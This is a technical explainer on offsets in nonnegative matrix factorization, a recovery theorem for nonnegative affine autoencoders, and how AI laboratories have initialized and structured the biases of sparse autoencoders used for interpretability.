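Laurberg and Hansen write that NMF can also fail to be unique when a code entry never reaches zero. By the shift identity of the two-feature example, a constant part H₀ of the codes is equivalent to an offset W₀ = WH₀, so their paper calls it a special case of its model. An offset W₀ can be rewritten as a constant part of the codes only if it is a nonnegative combination of the dictionary's columns.

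The Swimmer torso is not a combination of limb pictures, because its pixels are blank in all of them. But suppose that every image also contained a faint print of all 16 limb pictures at a strength of 0.1. The images would be the same whether this print was a background or every limb was always slightly present in every position. The affine model puts the print into the offset W₀ in either case, because the offset has no penalty. A coefficient of zero therefore means that a part is at its lowest level in the data, not necessarily that it is absent.

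### Photographs with a watermark

The last image test uses 197 business-card photographs of staff at Aalborg University, scaled to 30 by 40 pixels, with white coded as zero. The photographer had centered the faces by hand. Laurberg and Hansen added the same university watermark to every picture, and each method then produced 25 basis pictures.

Standard NMF gave very noisy pictures. With sparse NMF, about half the pictures showed the watermark, and many showed more than one part of a face. With the affine method, only one picture, the offset, contained the watermark, and most of the others showed a single part. Laurberg and Hansen also plotted the results along two axes, one for the watermark and one for hair. No vector from standard or sparse NMF captured the watermark without also capturing hair.

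The watermark is the only component of these photographs whose true form is known, and it is the same in every image by design. The test shows that the method can remove a constant background from realistic images. It is weaker evidence that the remaining pictures are the true parts of a face, because nobody knows what those parts are and the pictures were judged by eye. The paper doesn't report the value of λ or how much the results vary between runs.

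### Codes that sum to one

The only test with a numerical score is a simulation with N = 100 coordinates and D = 10 directions. The entries of W and W₀ are independent and uniformly distributed. Each data point's code entries are drawn from an exponential distribution and then scaled to sum to one. Laurberg and Hansen varied the number of data points, up to about 200, and compared the affine method with standard and sparse NMF, each with and without subtracting the row minimums first.

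They scored the methods on how well they recovered the separate components. Each direction, multiplied by its row of the code, gives a matrix X⁽ᵈ⁾, and the offset gives an eleventh, X⁽⁰⁾. If R⁽ᵈ⁾ is a method's estimate of X⁽ᵈ⁾, the error is

Σ_d ‖X⁽ᵈ⁾ − R⁽ᵈ⁾‖² / Σ_d ‖X⁽ᵈ⁾‖².

Standard and sparse NMF did not find the true factors. Subtracting the minimums helped, but the affine method did better. The paper acknowledges that these last two methods have an advantage because they build in the fact that one component is constant. The score also weights this constant component, the offset, heavily. The offset makes up about 85% of the denominator because its coefficient is 1 at every point, while a direction's code entry averages 0.1.

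The paper mentions no noise in this test, so the subtraction must have failed for another reason. A row's minimum equals its offset only if there is at least one data point where no direction contributes to that row. When codes sum to one, some direction always contributes, so the minimum overestimates the offset, whereas noise makes the estimate too low. With 200 points, a normal approximation puts the smallest value in a row about 0.27 above the true offset, on a scale where the entries of W run from 0 to 1.

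The same constraint creates a problem for the affine method. If every column of H sums to one, then 1ᵀH = 1ᵀ, and

WH + W₀1ᵀ = (W + W₀1ᵀ)H.

The right-hand side has no offset and fits just as well. The data depend only on the ten sums w_d + W₀, which are the corners of the region that contains all the data points. No point lies near W₀. We can subtract any vector m from every column of W and add it to the offset, as long as nothing becomes negative, so we cannot separate the offset from the dictionary by fit alone.

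The penalty still prefers some of these fits to others. It favors short columns, so it makes each entry of m as large as possible, which is the smallest entry in that row of W. For ten uniform entries, this is 1/11 on average. The three fits below all reproduce the data exactly, and the values are approximate averages for the paper's design:

| Offset | Columns of the dictionary | L1 norm of the code per point | Error on the paper's score |
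|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | w_d + W₀ | 10.8 | 1.00 |
| W₀ (the true factors) | w_d | 5.8 | 0 |
| W₀ + m | w_d − m | 5.0 | 0.05 |

An exact fit can therefore have an error of 1, the same as estimating every component as zero. The penalty keeps the affine method far from that solution. But the true factors are not the exact fit with the smallest penalty, so more data would not reduce the error to zero. The bias is small here because each row has ten independent uniform entries, and one of them is usually close to zero. If every entry of W were between 0.5 and 1, the exact fit with the smallest penalty would move at least 0.5 from each entry into the offset.

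Vu Thanh, Gillis and Lecron (2022), in *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization*, study models whose codes sum to one, and treat the same property as an advantage. If a film-rating site renumbers its scale from 1–5 to 0–4, the dictionary entries of such a model shift down by one and the codes stay the same. Ordinary NMF would typically give quite different results on the two scales. They also prove that a model with sum-to-one codes and an unconstrained dictionary is never identifiable, because the dictionary's corners can always move outwards. The model becomes identifiable when the dictionary's entries are limited to a known interval, such as the rating scale, enough of them lie at the ends of that interval, and the codes contain enough zeros. In the recovery test, a result of this kind could at best determine the corners w_d + W₀, but not how much of each corner is offset.

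Laurberg and Hansen say in their abstract that the affine model has "improved uniqueness properties". This is fair as a comparison with ordinary NMF, since fixing the offset's coefficient at 1 rules out the mixing seen in the planar simulation, and leaving the offset out of the penalty separates the torso from the limbs. However, they support the claim with simulations, not a uniqueness theorem. Laurberg and colleagues wrote a year later that affine NMF "can make NMF unique" for data with a constant added to each row, again without a theorem for the affine case. The recovery test shows that any such theorem needs a condition on the codes, because the offset is not unique when the codes always sum to one.

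### Later models and algorithms

*Extracting Gene Expression Profiles Common to Colon and Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma* (Badea, 2008) extends NMF with a nonnegative offset for each gene, which absorbs the gene's constant level of activity. Some genes are active at nearly the same level in every tissue sample, and ordinary NMF spreads them over several gene clusters. In a synthetic test with 50 constant genes, ordinary NMF built them from combinations of clusters, while the offset model left them out of every cluster and recovered the original sample groups more accurately.

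Badea then factorized a pancreatic cancer dataset and a colon cancer dataset together, with shared gene clusters but separate offsets. The cluster that best distinguished pancreatic tumors from normal tissue was also active in 91 of 182 colon tumors. R Documentation's *NMF Multiplicative Update for NMF with Offset Models* describes an R implementation of the single-dataset version.

Badea's objective has no L1 penalty, so it can't break ties between equally good fits the way Laurberg and Hansen's does. If every sample belonged to exactly one cluster at the same strength, putting a constant gene in every cluster would fit the data as well as putting it in the offset. The algorithm's random starting values would then determine which solution it returned.

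Hou, Xing and Xu (2014), in *HALS-based algorithm for affine non-negative matrix factorization*, keep the affine model but replace the multiplicative updates, which they say converge too slowly and don't guarantee nonnegative factors. If the data and starting values are nonnegative, these updates cannot make the factors negative, so the second objection seems to apply only to data with negative entries, which noise can produce.

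Their alternative, hierarchical alternating least squares, solves for one column or one row of the code at a time with everything else fixed, and sets negative results to zero. The offset fits into this scheme as a column whose code entry is always 1. Its best value is the average of X − WH in each row, or zero if that average is negative. An offset entry that reaches zero can become positive again later, whereas a multiplicative update can never change an entry that is exactly zero. Hou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data.

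Shift-NMF also adds a constant, but for a different purpose. Green and Bailey (2023), in *Algorithms for Non-Negative Matrix Factorization on Noisy Data With Negative Values*, work with astronomical spectra, in which the true signal is never negative but the measurements can be. They choose a number y large enough to make all the data nonnegative and add it to both the data and the model:

‖(X + y) − (WH + y)‖².

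The two shifts cancel, so they don't change the best W and H. The shift only keeps the numerators of the multiplicative updates from becoming negative. Unlike W₀, y is not estimated and doesn't describe anything in the data. A y larger than necessary slows the algorithm because it brings the update fractions closer to 1. Green and Bailey's second algorithm, Nearly-NMF, therefore uses the smallest shift that keeps each update nonnegative.

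The usual alternative is to replace negative measurements with zero, which can create a false offset. Green and Bailey simulated 500 noisy spectra with two peaks and no background. After this clipping, weighted NMF produced a positive baseline away from the peaks, whereas both of their methods correctly went down to zero. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ around a true value of zero, clipping raises the average to σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. An affine model fitted to the clipped data would learn this value as part of its offset.

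## When a nonnegative affine autoencoder recovers its sources

Laurberg and Hansen had no uniqueness theorem for affine NMF. In January 2026, Dorrell and colleagues proved one for a closely related model, the nonnegative affine autoencoder. It also has an offset and nonnegative codes, but its dictionary entries can have either sign. The theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition on the data for the model to recover the true factors. Dorrell and colleagues believe it is the first result on semi-nonnegative factorization to do so.

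### The model and what counts as recovery

The data have the form x = As. The columns of A are the true directions, and s lists the amounts of each direction in one data point, which the paper calls sources. Sources can be negative. The columns of A must be linearly independent, so there can't be more sources than input dimensions. The autoencoder computes a code z and rebuilds x from it exactly:

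z = W_in x + b_in, with no negative entry in z

x = W_out z + b_out

Among all the weights and biases that do this, the theorem concerns those that minimize

average of ‖z‖² + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²),

where the squared norm of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries. The weight cost prevents the same rescaling that unit-length columns prevent in a sparse autoencoder. The biases cost nothing. In the terms of a sparse autoencoder, b_out is the decoder bias and b_in is the encoder bias, but there is no ReLU. Instead, b_in must be large enough to keep every hidden unit at or above zero on every data point.

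Recovery means that each hidden unit is an affine function of at most one source, z = ws + constant, and that every source has at least one unit. Several units may share a source. The theorem doesn't recover the constant. If we add a vector c to all the data, the model can add c to b_out and subtract W_in c from b_in without changing the code or the objective. The code's zero therefore depends only on the objective, and we can't recover a source's original zero from it.

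### Where the cost puts zero

Let s̄ be a source minus its mean, v its variance, and m the distance from its mean down to its minimum. A unit z = ws̄ + b with positive w has a mean square of w²v + b², and it stays nonnegative only if b is at least wm. The cheapest choice is therefore

z = w(s̄ − min s̄), with mean square w²(v + m²).

This makes the code grounded. The unit could also measure downwards from the source's maximum. If the maximum is a distance M above the mean, the penalty is then w²(v + M²), so it is smallest when the unit's zero is at whichever end of the range is nearer the mean. Dorrell and colleagues reverse the sign of any source whose maximum is nearer the mean than its minimum, so that m is never larger than M.

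In the two-feature example, English text adds 2 units to 90% of the points. The variance is 0.36, and the mean is 1.8 above "not English" and 0.2 below "English". The squared activity penalty is 3.6w² when measured from "not English" and 0.4w² when measured from "English", so it flips this feature under the same condition as the L1 penalty does.

When recovery succeeds, b_out is the point where every source is at its chosen end, and the encoder simplifies to z = W_in(x − b_out). A model of this kind therefore needs no separate encoder bias if it subtracts the decoder bias from its input.

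### The price of mixing two sources

A unit that carries two sources needs a bias large enough to keep its activity nonnegative when their combination is at its lowest value. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues used this fact to prove the first theorem about this model in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022). They assumed that the sources are independent, with equal variances and a range from −a to a, and that the columns of A are perpendicular and equal in length. Independent sources can reach their extremes together, so a unit with weights w₁ and w₂ needs a bias of a(|w₁| + |w₂|). The square of this bias contains the term 2a²|w₁||w₂|, which vanishes only if one of the weights is zero. For a fixed norm of W_out, the codes that minimize the loss therefore have one source per unit.

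Their simulations were consistent with this. Linear networks trained on six uniformly distributed sources separated them only when training combined nonnegativity with penalties on both activity and weights. Constraints that made the code sparse did not separate the sources.

Independence is a stronger assumption than necessary. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, still assumed perpendicular directions but found an exact condition for any set of sources. The condition depends on the sources' correlations and on which extreme combinations of their values occur.

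Suppose that two uncorrelated sources each run from −1 to 1, and that they fill the part of this square where |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ c. One code has a unit for s₁ and a unit for s₂. Another has units for (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. If the two sources have the same variance, this rotation changes neither the total variance of the code nor the weight costs, and only the biases differ:

| Region filled by the sources | Squared biases, one source per unit | Squared biases, rotated code |
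|---|---|---|
| Whole square, c = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Square with its corners cut off, c = 1.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.125 + 1.125 = 2.25 |
| Diamond, c = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |

The rotated code has a penalty of c², which is the lower of the two when c is below √2 (about 1.41). In the diamond, one source must be at its mean whenever the other is at an extreme, so a unit that encodes both needs only a small bias, even though the sources are uncorrelated.

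According to a corollary in the 2024 paper, the autoencoder always recovers sources for which every combination of extremes occurs, however strongly they are correlated. Because reconstruction must be exact, even one data point can change the code. Dorrell and colleagues show a dataset in which deleting a single point turns a separated code into a mixed one.

The same tendency appeared in nonlinear networks. In one experiment, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions contained the pixel and its position within that region. Removing extreme combinations of the two answers made the hidden units mix them. Correlating the answers without excluding any combination caused less mixing at the same level of mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence.

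### Tight scattering

The 2026 theorem allows the columns of A to point in any linearly independent directions. Let G = AᵀA, which holds the dot products between them, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the sources. D is a diagonal matrix with entries

D_jj = √[(v_j + m_j² + λ(G⁻¹)_jj) / (λG_jj)].

If a single unit carries source j alone, its cheapest weight w_j satisfies 1/w_j² = D_jj. The matrix that decides the question is

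F = λDGD − λG⁻¹ − Σ.

The terms on the diagonal of F cancel to leave F_jj = m_j², where m_j is the minimum of the jth centered source. The off-diagonal entries combine the effects of correlated sources and overlapping directions.

Now start from the best code with one source per unit, and add a faint unit with weights w on the centered sources. Its bias must be at least −min_i wᵀs̄_i, where i runs over the data points. To leading order, the new unit raises the total cost if

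(min_i wᵀs̄_i)² > wᵀFw,

and lowers it if the left side is smaller. Separate units are therefore optimal only if no w makes the left side smaller.

Dorrell and colleagues express this requirement as a shape. Let E be the set of points y with yᵀF⁻¹y = 1, which is an ellipse for two sources when F is positive definite (has only positive eigenvalues). Let Conv(S̄) be the convex hull of the centered sources, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The sources are tightly scattered with respect to A if:

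1. Conv(S̄) ⊇ E, so the hull encloses the ellipse.
2. Conv(S̄)\* ∩ bd E\* = {c e_k : c ≠ 0}, where the star denotes a dual set, bd a boundary and e_k the axis of source k. In words, the hull touches the ellipse only where the tangent is perpendicular to a source's axis.

The theorem states that the optimal autoencoder recovers the sources if and only if they are tightly scattered.

For A = I, the matrix F has m_j² on its diagonal and minus the covariances elsewhere, and λ drops out. Two uncorrelated sources that each run from −1 to 1 give F = I, so E is the unit circle. Sources that fill the square satisfy both conditions, because the square encloses the circle and touches it only at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Sources that fill the diamond fail the first condition, because its edges cut through the circle. Sources that fill the unit disc satisfy the first condition but not the second, because their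 hull touches the circle everywhere, and every rotation of the code has the same loss.

Conditions of this type come from work on ordinary NMF. Fu, Huang and Sidiropoulos (2017), in *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, proved one for nonnegative codes and a dictionary with entries of either sign, with no offset. Their method fixes each source's total over the data and then chooses the exact fit with the smallest det(WᵀW). It recovers the factors if the cone spanned by the codes contains a particular circular cone. The circular cone touches every face of the nonnegative region, so each source must be zero on some data points. The condition is not necessary for recovery, and the circular cone is the same for every dictionary. Tight scattering starts from centered sources, so it doesn't need a known zero, but its ellipse changes with A, λ and the covariances.

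The ellipse test is reliable only if F is positive definite. Otherwise E is unbounded and no hull can contain it. The 2024 paper concludes that the optimal code must then mix, but the inequality shows that this isn't always true. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are each present on 10% of the data and occur together on 5%. F then has 0.01 on the diagonal and −0.04 off it, so one eigenvalue is −0.03. But all four combinations of presence and absence occur, so by the paper's own corollary the autoencoder recovers both features, and the inequality gives the same result. Rare features that tend to occur together can easily produce an F that isn't positive definite, so the inequality is the safer test for them.

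### Overlapping directions

When two columns of A point in similar directions, the weights are smaller if some units respond to both sources with the same sign. When the columns point in opposing directions, the weights are smaller if some units respond to the two sources with opposite signs. This effect can add to or counteract the reduction in bias.

For two directions of length one with dot product g, the off-diagonal entry of F is approximately, when λ is small,

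F₁₂ ≈ g√[(v₁ + m₁²)(v₂ + m₂²)] − cov(s₁, s₂).

The inequality then gives a range of values for g:

| Sources | F₁₂ for small λ | Recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the square from −1 to 1 | 1.33g | g between −0.75 and 0.75 |
| Six equally likely points: (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and their negatives | 1.67g − 0.33 | g between 0.5 and 0.8 |
| Two independent features, each present on 10% of the data | 0.1g | g between −0.9 and 0.1 |

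In the first row, overlap prevents recovery once the angle between the directions falls below about 41 degrees. In the second row, the optimal code mixes the sources when the directions are perpendicular, and a moderate positive overlap produces recovery. The code mixes because the difference s₁ − s₂ is at most 1 at all six points, so a unit that carries the difference needs only a small bias. A moderate positive overlap favors units that carry the sum instead, and the two effects offset each other. Dorrell and colleagues demonstrate both cases numerically. One of their datasets gives separate units for perpendicular directions but mixed units for opposing ones, and another gives separate units only when the directions are partly aligned.

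The third row sets a strict limit for sparse features. If two independent features are each present on a fraction p of the data, with p below one half, the upper limit on g is p. Sparse features rarely occur together, so a unit that responds to both adds little squared activity, while it saves weight in proportion to g. For features present on one token in a thousand, a dot product just over 0.001 would be enough for mixing to lower the total penalty.

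The directions in the two-feature example have a dot product of 0.6. Flipping English reverses its direction and changes the dot product to −0.6, which is within the allowed range. By the full formula, the autoencoder recovers both features if λ is below about 0.029, with its origin at (5, 1). If English text made up 10% of the data instead of 90%, English would not be flipped, the dot product would stay at 0.6, and the optimal code would mix the features for every λ. Raising λ makes the overlap matter more, so recovery fails for any two directions that aren't perpendicular once λ is large enough.

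### Necessity and sufficiency

One half of the proof shows that the first condition is necessary. If some w violates the inequality, adding the faint mixed unit lowers the objective, so the best separated code is not optimal.

For the other half, Dorrell and colleagues have to rule out a code with a lower objective value far from the separated one. This is hard because the problem is not convex in the weights. Exchanging two hidden units gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two generally doesn't reconstruct the data. They therefore rewrite the problem in terms of the matrix Q = ZᵀZ, which holds the dot product between the codes of every pair of data points. Exchanging units leaves Q unchanged, and both the objective and the set of allowed matrices are convex in Q. Every local minimum is then a global one, so a separated code that no small change can improve is optimal.

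A direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. Let V be the matrix whose rows are the units' weights on the centered sources. If the inequality (with equality allowed) holds for every w, replacing each unit's squared bias with wᵀFw cannot increase the objective. This gives a lower bound that is a convex function of VᵀV. The separated code minimizes this bound and attains it, so no other code has a lower objective value. This argument does not require F to be positive definite.

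The last step is to prove uniqueness. The W_out term of the objective is strictly convex in VᵀV. Apart from its bias, any other optimal code must therefore be a rotation or reflection of the separated code, and its bias vector must have the same length. The second condition then rules out every rotation or reflection except those that reorder the units.

The convexity argument needs at least as many hidden units as data points. But the best separated code uses only one unit per source, and if mixing sources can lower the objective, one additional unit is enough to do so. The theorem therefore holds whenever there are more hidden units than sources. It describes the optimum but not how to reach it, because optimizing over the allowed matrices Q is NP-hard, meaning no efficient general algorithm is known.

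### One channel or two

A unit with an affine encoder has to respond across a source's whole range. Dorrell and colleagues also study a single variable I without requiring the encoder to be affine. The code can be any nonnegative function of I from which an affine readout recovers I exactly. They minimize the average squared activity plus λ times the squared readout weights.

The optimal code has at most two kinds of unit. ON units respond to values above some dividing point and OFF units to values below it, as in the retina. Suppose that the lowest value of I is 0. An ON channel alone costs 2√(λ⟨I²⟩), where the angle brackets denote an average. Moving the dividing point up from 0 by a small amount β introduces an OFF unit that is active only when I = 0. It adds 2β√λ · √P(I=0) to the cost, while the smaller range of the ON unit saves 2β√λ · ⟨I⟩/√⟨I²⟩. A single channel is therefore best when

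P(I = 0) > ⟨I⟩² / ⟨I²⟩.

For a variable with only two values, the right-hand side equals the fraction of the time it is on, so the condition holds when the variable is on less than half the time. If it is on more than half the time, the lowest-cost code is the flipped one, which uses a single OFF channel. Splitting a two-valued variable never lowers the cost.

A variable whose strength varies can benefit from being split into two channels. If I is spread evenly between 0 and its maximum, it is almost never exactly zero and the right-hand side is ¾, so the optimal code has both channels. By symmetry, the code's zero is then in the middle of the range. But ⟨I⟩²/⟨I²⟩ is at most the fraction of the data on which I is positive, so a feature that is absent from more than half the data keeps a single channel, where zero means absent.

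### Differences from a sparse autoencoder

The theorem doesn't cover data with more true directions than dimensions, because G then has no inverse and F is undefined. Overcomplete dictionaries are meant for such data.

The missing ReLU matters even with only two sources. The theorem of Whittington and colleagues originally did not require the code to be a linear function of the sources, and a corrected version of their paper gives a counterexample to the original version. It has two independent sources, uniform between −1 and 1, with perpendicular directions of length one. Four units apply a ReLU to (s₁ + s₂)/√2, to (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and to the negatives of both. Every unit mixes the sources, yet the average squared activity is ⅔, the lowest possible for a nonnegative code with the same output weight norm. The best linear code with that norm has an average of 4/3.

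A sparse autoencoder with four latents could compute this code. It could also use ReLUs of s₁, s₂ and their negatives, which would have the same L2 penalty of ⅔, so the L2 penalty no longer identifies the sources. The average L1 penalty is lower for the mixed code, at 0.94 compared with 1. These sources are dense, though, and an L1 penalty affects sparse ones differently.

Sparse autoencoders also don't reconstruct their data exactly. In an appendix, Dorrell and colleagues replace exact reconstruction with a squared-error term and prove that a modified tight-scattering condition still guarantees recovery. They have to find the best strengths for the units numerically. In their example, a network with weak regularization recovers the sources, while one given the same data but stronger regularization mixes them.

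Allowing errors also reduces the influence of rare points. The 2024 paper tests four data points at the corners of a square, one with a probability of 1% and the others with 33% each. With a high penalty on errors, the network keeps the sources separate. With a lower penalty, it reconstructs the rare corner poorly and mixes the sources. For an autoencoder that fits imperfectly, the extreme combinations have to occur often enough that errors on them add a large penalty.

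The activity cost in the theorem is the sum of squares, whereas the original sparse autoencoders use an L1 penalty. Dorrell and colleagues examined other activity costs in 2024, again with an affine encoder and perpendicular directions. If all extreme combinations occur, separate units are strictly best for every Lp cost with p above 1. For p = 1, their result guarantees only a tie, because the average activity of a unit with two sources is the sum of the averages for two separate units.

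The 2026 paper includes a sparse autoencoder among its convex problems, but with a modified L1 penalty that sums each latent's activity over the whole dataset and squares the total. The convexity result also assumes at least as many latents as data points, whereas Bricken and colleagues used far fewer latents than activation vectors.

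## How AI laboratories have set the biases of sparse autoencoders

The recovery theorem describes the best possible biases, not how training finds them. A sparse autoencoder learns its biases by gradient descent from some starting value. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have chosen different starting values and have disagreed about whether the encoder should subtract the decoder bias from its input. Anthropic introduced the subtraction in 2023 and published a set-up without it in April 2024. Google DeepMind still used the subtraction to train the autoencoders it released in December 2025.

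### What the subtraction can and cannot change

Let c = b_e − W_e b_d. Then

ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e) = ReLU(W_e x + c).

Any autoencoder that subtracts b_d before encoding can be converted into one that encodes x directly, by keeping W_e, W_d and b_d and replacing the encoder bias b_e with c = b_e − W_e b_d. Setting b_e = c + W_e b_d reverses the conversion. The two versions give the same code and reconstruction for every input, so they have the same training loss and the same minimum loss, whatever the sparsity penalty. The conversion requires each latent to have its own encoder bias, because c has one entry per latent and each entry must be free to take any value.

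In the two-feature example, with the offset at (3, 1), an encoder with the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) computes the exact codes. It needs no encoder bias if it subtracts the offset first, and otherwise needs the bias c = (−2.25, −1.25). For English text with a citation, (5.6, 1.8), the encoder with this bias computes 5.6 − 1.35 − 2.25 = 2 and 2.25 − 1.25 = 1, the correct code. The value −2.25 only cancels the effect of the offset, though it could be mistaken for a high threshold. Encoder biases from autoencoders that subtract the offset first therefore can't be compared with biases from those that don't until one set has been converted.

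Subtracting b_d from the input can still change how training goes. Let g_i be the derivative of the loss with respect to the input to latent i's ReLU. For one data point, the derivative with respect to the latent's encoder weights is g_i(x − b_d) with the subtraction and g_i x without it. If all activations share a large constant vector, then without the subtraction every update to these weights contains a multiple of that vector. Changing the decoder bias b_d shifts the output in both cases, but it moves the latents' firing boundaries only with the subtraction.

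The two versions can also differ at initialization. When the encoder bias is zero, a latent's firing boundary passes through b_d if the encoder subtracts b_d from its input, and through the zero vector if it doesn't. They therefore start as the same function if b_d is initialized to zero, but not if it is initialized to the geometric median.

### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

Bricken and colleagues introduced the subtraction of a bias from the input after their autoencoder failed on toy problems until it had a learned bias at both its input and its output. They tied the two biases together as b_d and initialized it at the geometric median of the data. The toy result is good evidence that the model needs an offset, but weaker evidence for the subtraction, because an autoencoder with an encoder bias and an output bias can already represent the same solutions. They don't report a separate result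 for that version, but if it also failed, the problem was in training.

Bricken and colleagues also reset some encoder biases during training. At four points in the first 100,000 of a million steps, they looked for latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps. They gave each of these a new decoder direction, copied from an input that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They pointed its encoder weights the same way, at only a fifth of the average length, and reset its encoder bias to zero. They call the reset of length and bias crucial because it makes the revived latent fire only weakly and only on similar inputs. The whole procedure did better than both no resampling and ordinary random reinitialization, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of resetting the bias.

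In very wide autoencoders, most latents fired extremely rarely and had no obvious meaning. In one run, these latents typically fired on about one token in ten million, compared with one in 100,000 for the latents that people could interpret. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work, found that the rare latents had almost identical encoder vectors, even across different random seeds, but their decoder vectors looked random.

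The following February, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, traced the shared encoder direction to the subtraction. The rare latents had almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons of the language model that were only weakly active across the dataset. Suppose such a neuron is at 0 on 99% of tokens and at 0.5 on the rest, so that its mean is 0.005. If b_d is also 0.005 in that position, the encoder receives −0.005 from this neuron on 99% of tokens. Because this input hardly ever changes, it works like a bias, and a positive weight on it lowers the latent's activity by the same amount on almost every token.

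Whenever training pushes a latent's activity down, it therefore lowers b_e and raises the weights on inputs like this one. In Anthropic's account, a rare latent never learned a useful decoder direction. Training pushes it down each time it fires, until its weights on the more active neurons are close to zero and mostly the weights on the weak ones remain. Since all latents receive the same near-constant inputs, these leftover weights all point the same way. The Adam optimizer, which Bricken and colleagues used, may have contributed. It divides each parameter's step by the size of its recent gradients, so weights on tiny inputs can grow about as fast as any others.

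Anthropic presents this as a possible explanation and says that experiments on larger models confirmed some of its implications. The note doesn't compare training with and without the subtraction. It attributes the loss of the latents themselves to the L1 penalty rather than the subtraction, because the penalty can stop a latent from activating before it has learned to represent anything useful.

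Anthropic's finding is a reason to avoid subtracting b_d from activations taken just after a ReLU, but not everywhere in the model. Bricken and colleagues used such activations, so the subtraction turned the zeros of inactive neurons into constants. In the residual stream, coordinates can already have averages far from zero, and subtracting b_d there can remove a constant input instead of creating one.

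The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a new set-up in which the encoder is ReLU(W_e x + b_e) and both biases start at zero. Anthropic gives no reason for dropping either the subtraction or the geometric median, but says it generally welcomes changes that consistently lower the loss by at least 1% and changes that simplify the set-up at roughly equal loss. By the folding argument, removing the subtraction could easily qualify as such a simplification.

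The old set-up had often produced many dead or nearly identical latents at large sizes. The new one worked much better. Fewer than 1% of latents were dead at the end of training, and the dictionaries could grow to several million latents. But Anthropic had changed many things at once. It stopped fixing the length of the decoder columns and instead multiplied each latent's penalty by its column's length, which it believed was the most important change. It also started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and raised the penalty coefficient gradually from zero. Anthropic says it didn't ablate every decision, so we can't tell from these results what effect the new treatment of the biases had.

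By January 2025 the encoder biases no longer started at zero. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), the team uses a sample of the data to set each latent's initial bias so that the latent fires on a fraction 10,000/m of the sample, where m is the number of latents. About 10,000 latents therefore fire on each data point initially, whatever the size of the dictionary. With a million latents, each one initially fires on 1% of the data.

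At the start of training, this rule does what the subtraction was meant to do. Suppose we add a vector v to every activation. For a latent with encoder weights w, this raises w·x by w·v on every data point. To keep the firing rate the same, the rule must lower the latent's bias by w·v, which cancels the change, so the same latents fire on each data point as before. A constant in the data therefore can't make some latents fire constantly and others never, at least not at the first step. The decoder bias still starts at zero and has to learn the constant.

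Anthropic thinks this way of initializing the encoder biases is important for avoiding dead latents, but says it hasn't extensively ablated its decisions. The same setup applies a small penalty to latents that don't fire, which the team found "extremely helpful" against the same problem, so it is unknown how much of the benefit comes from the biases.

The 2025 set-up also covers models that take one set of activations as input and reconstruct another. In these models b_d belongs to the output, which may have a different number of coordinates from the input, so it may be impossible to subtract b_d from the input. This would be a sufficient reason to leave the subtraction out, but Anthropic doesn't give it as its reason.

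### OpenAI's top-k encoder

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with up to 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4. They call the shared bias b_pre. For comparison they also trained ReLU autoencoders, which subtract b_pre and have a separate encoder bias, like Anthropic's original. The equations for their own top-k model are

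z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

The folding argument fails here because there is no encoder bias to absorb the subtraction, so the subtraction changes which codes are possible. Suppose each activation x is a single number between 4 and 6, and the autoencoder has two latents, with directions +1 and −1, and keeps one at a time. With b_pre = 5, one latent can measure how far x lies above 5 and the other how far it lies below. Without the subtraction, each latent's input is a multiple of x. Since x is always positive, the autoencoder keeps the same latent on every data point, and neither latent can switch on at 5.

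The published equation may not match the software, however. A program on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, is marked as an adaptation of OpenAI's released code, and its encoder computes

relu(topk(encoder(x − pre_bias) + latent_bias)).

The latent_bias in this line is a trainable number for each latent, initialized at zero. With it, the folding argument works again, and the subtraction matters only for training. Because this code is an adaptation, it is indirect evidence of what OpenAI trained. Still, anyone who relies on the argument for a particular top-k autoencoder should look for this parameter in its code as well as in the paper's equation.

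Gao and colleagues initialize b_pre to the geometric median of a sample of the data, following Anthropic. Before that, they subtract the average of each activation vector's coordinates from that vector and scale the result to length one. Like LayerNorm, this subtraction averages within each vector, so it can leave a constant vector in the data for b_pre to capture.

They also discuss the learning rate of b_pre. If all activations were ten times as large, b_pre would have to move ten times as far, but Adam's steps would stay about the same size, so in theory its learning rate should grow in proportion to the activations. In practice, they found that an extremely wide range of learning rates made little difference to quality. This may be partly because a bias that starts near the middle of the data doesn't have far to move. The finding is firmer support than most of the bias choices have, but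 it concerns only the speed of learning, not whether to subtract the bias or where to start it.

To prevent dead latents, Gao and colleagues instead initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7% of latents died in the 16-million-latent autoencoder, compared with up to 90% without such measures.

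### Google DeepMind's practice of folding after training

The Gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues has two encoder biases per latent. One belongs to a gate, which decides whether the latent fires, and the other to a calculation of how strongly it fires. Both parts subtract the decoder bias b_dec (which they call the "centering term") from the input, so the folding argument applies to each separately. In an appendix, they use this to set the pre-encoder bias to zero "without loss of generality".

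The appendix then shows that the gated encoder is equivalent to a single layer with a JumpReLU, a function that passes on any value above a threshold unchanged and replaces everything else with zero. If the gate's weights are w and the other part's weights are ρw, the threshold is

θ = b_mag − ρ b_gate.

Folding the subtraction into the two biases changes b_mag by −ρw·b_dec and b_gate by −w·b_dec. These changes cancel in the formula, so the threshold is the same with or without the subtraction.

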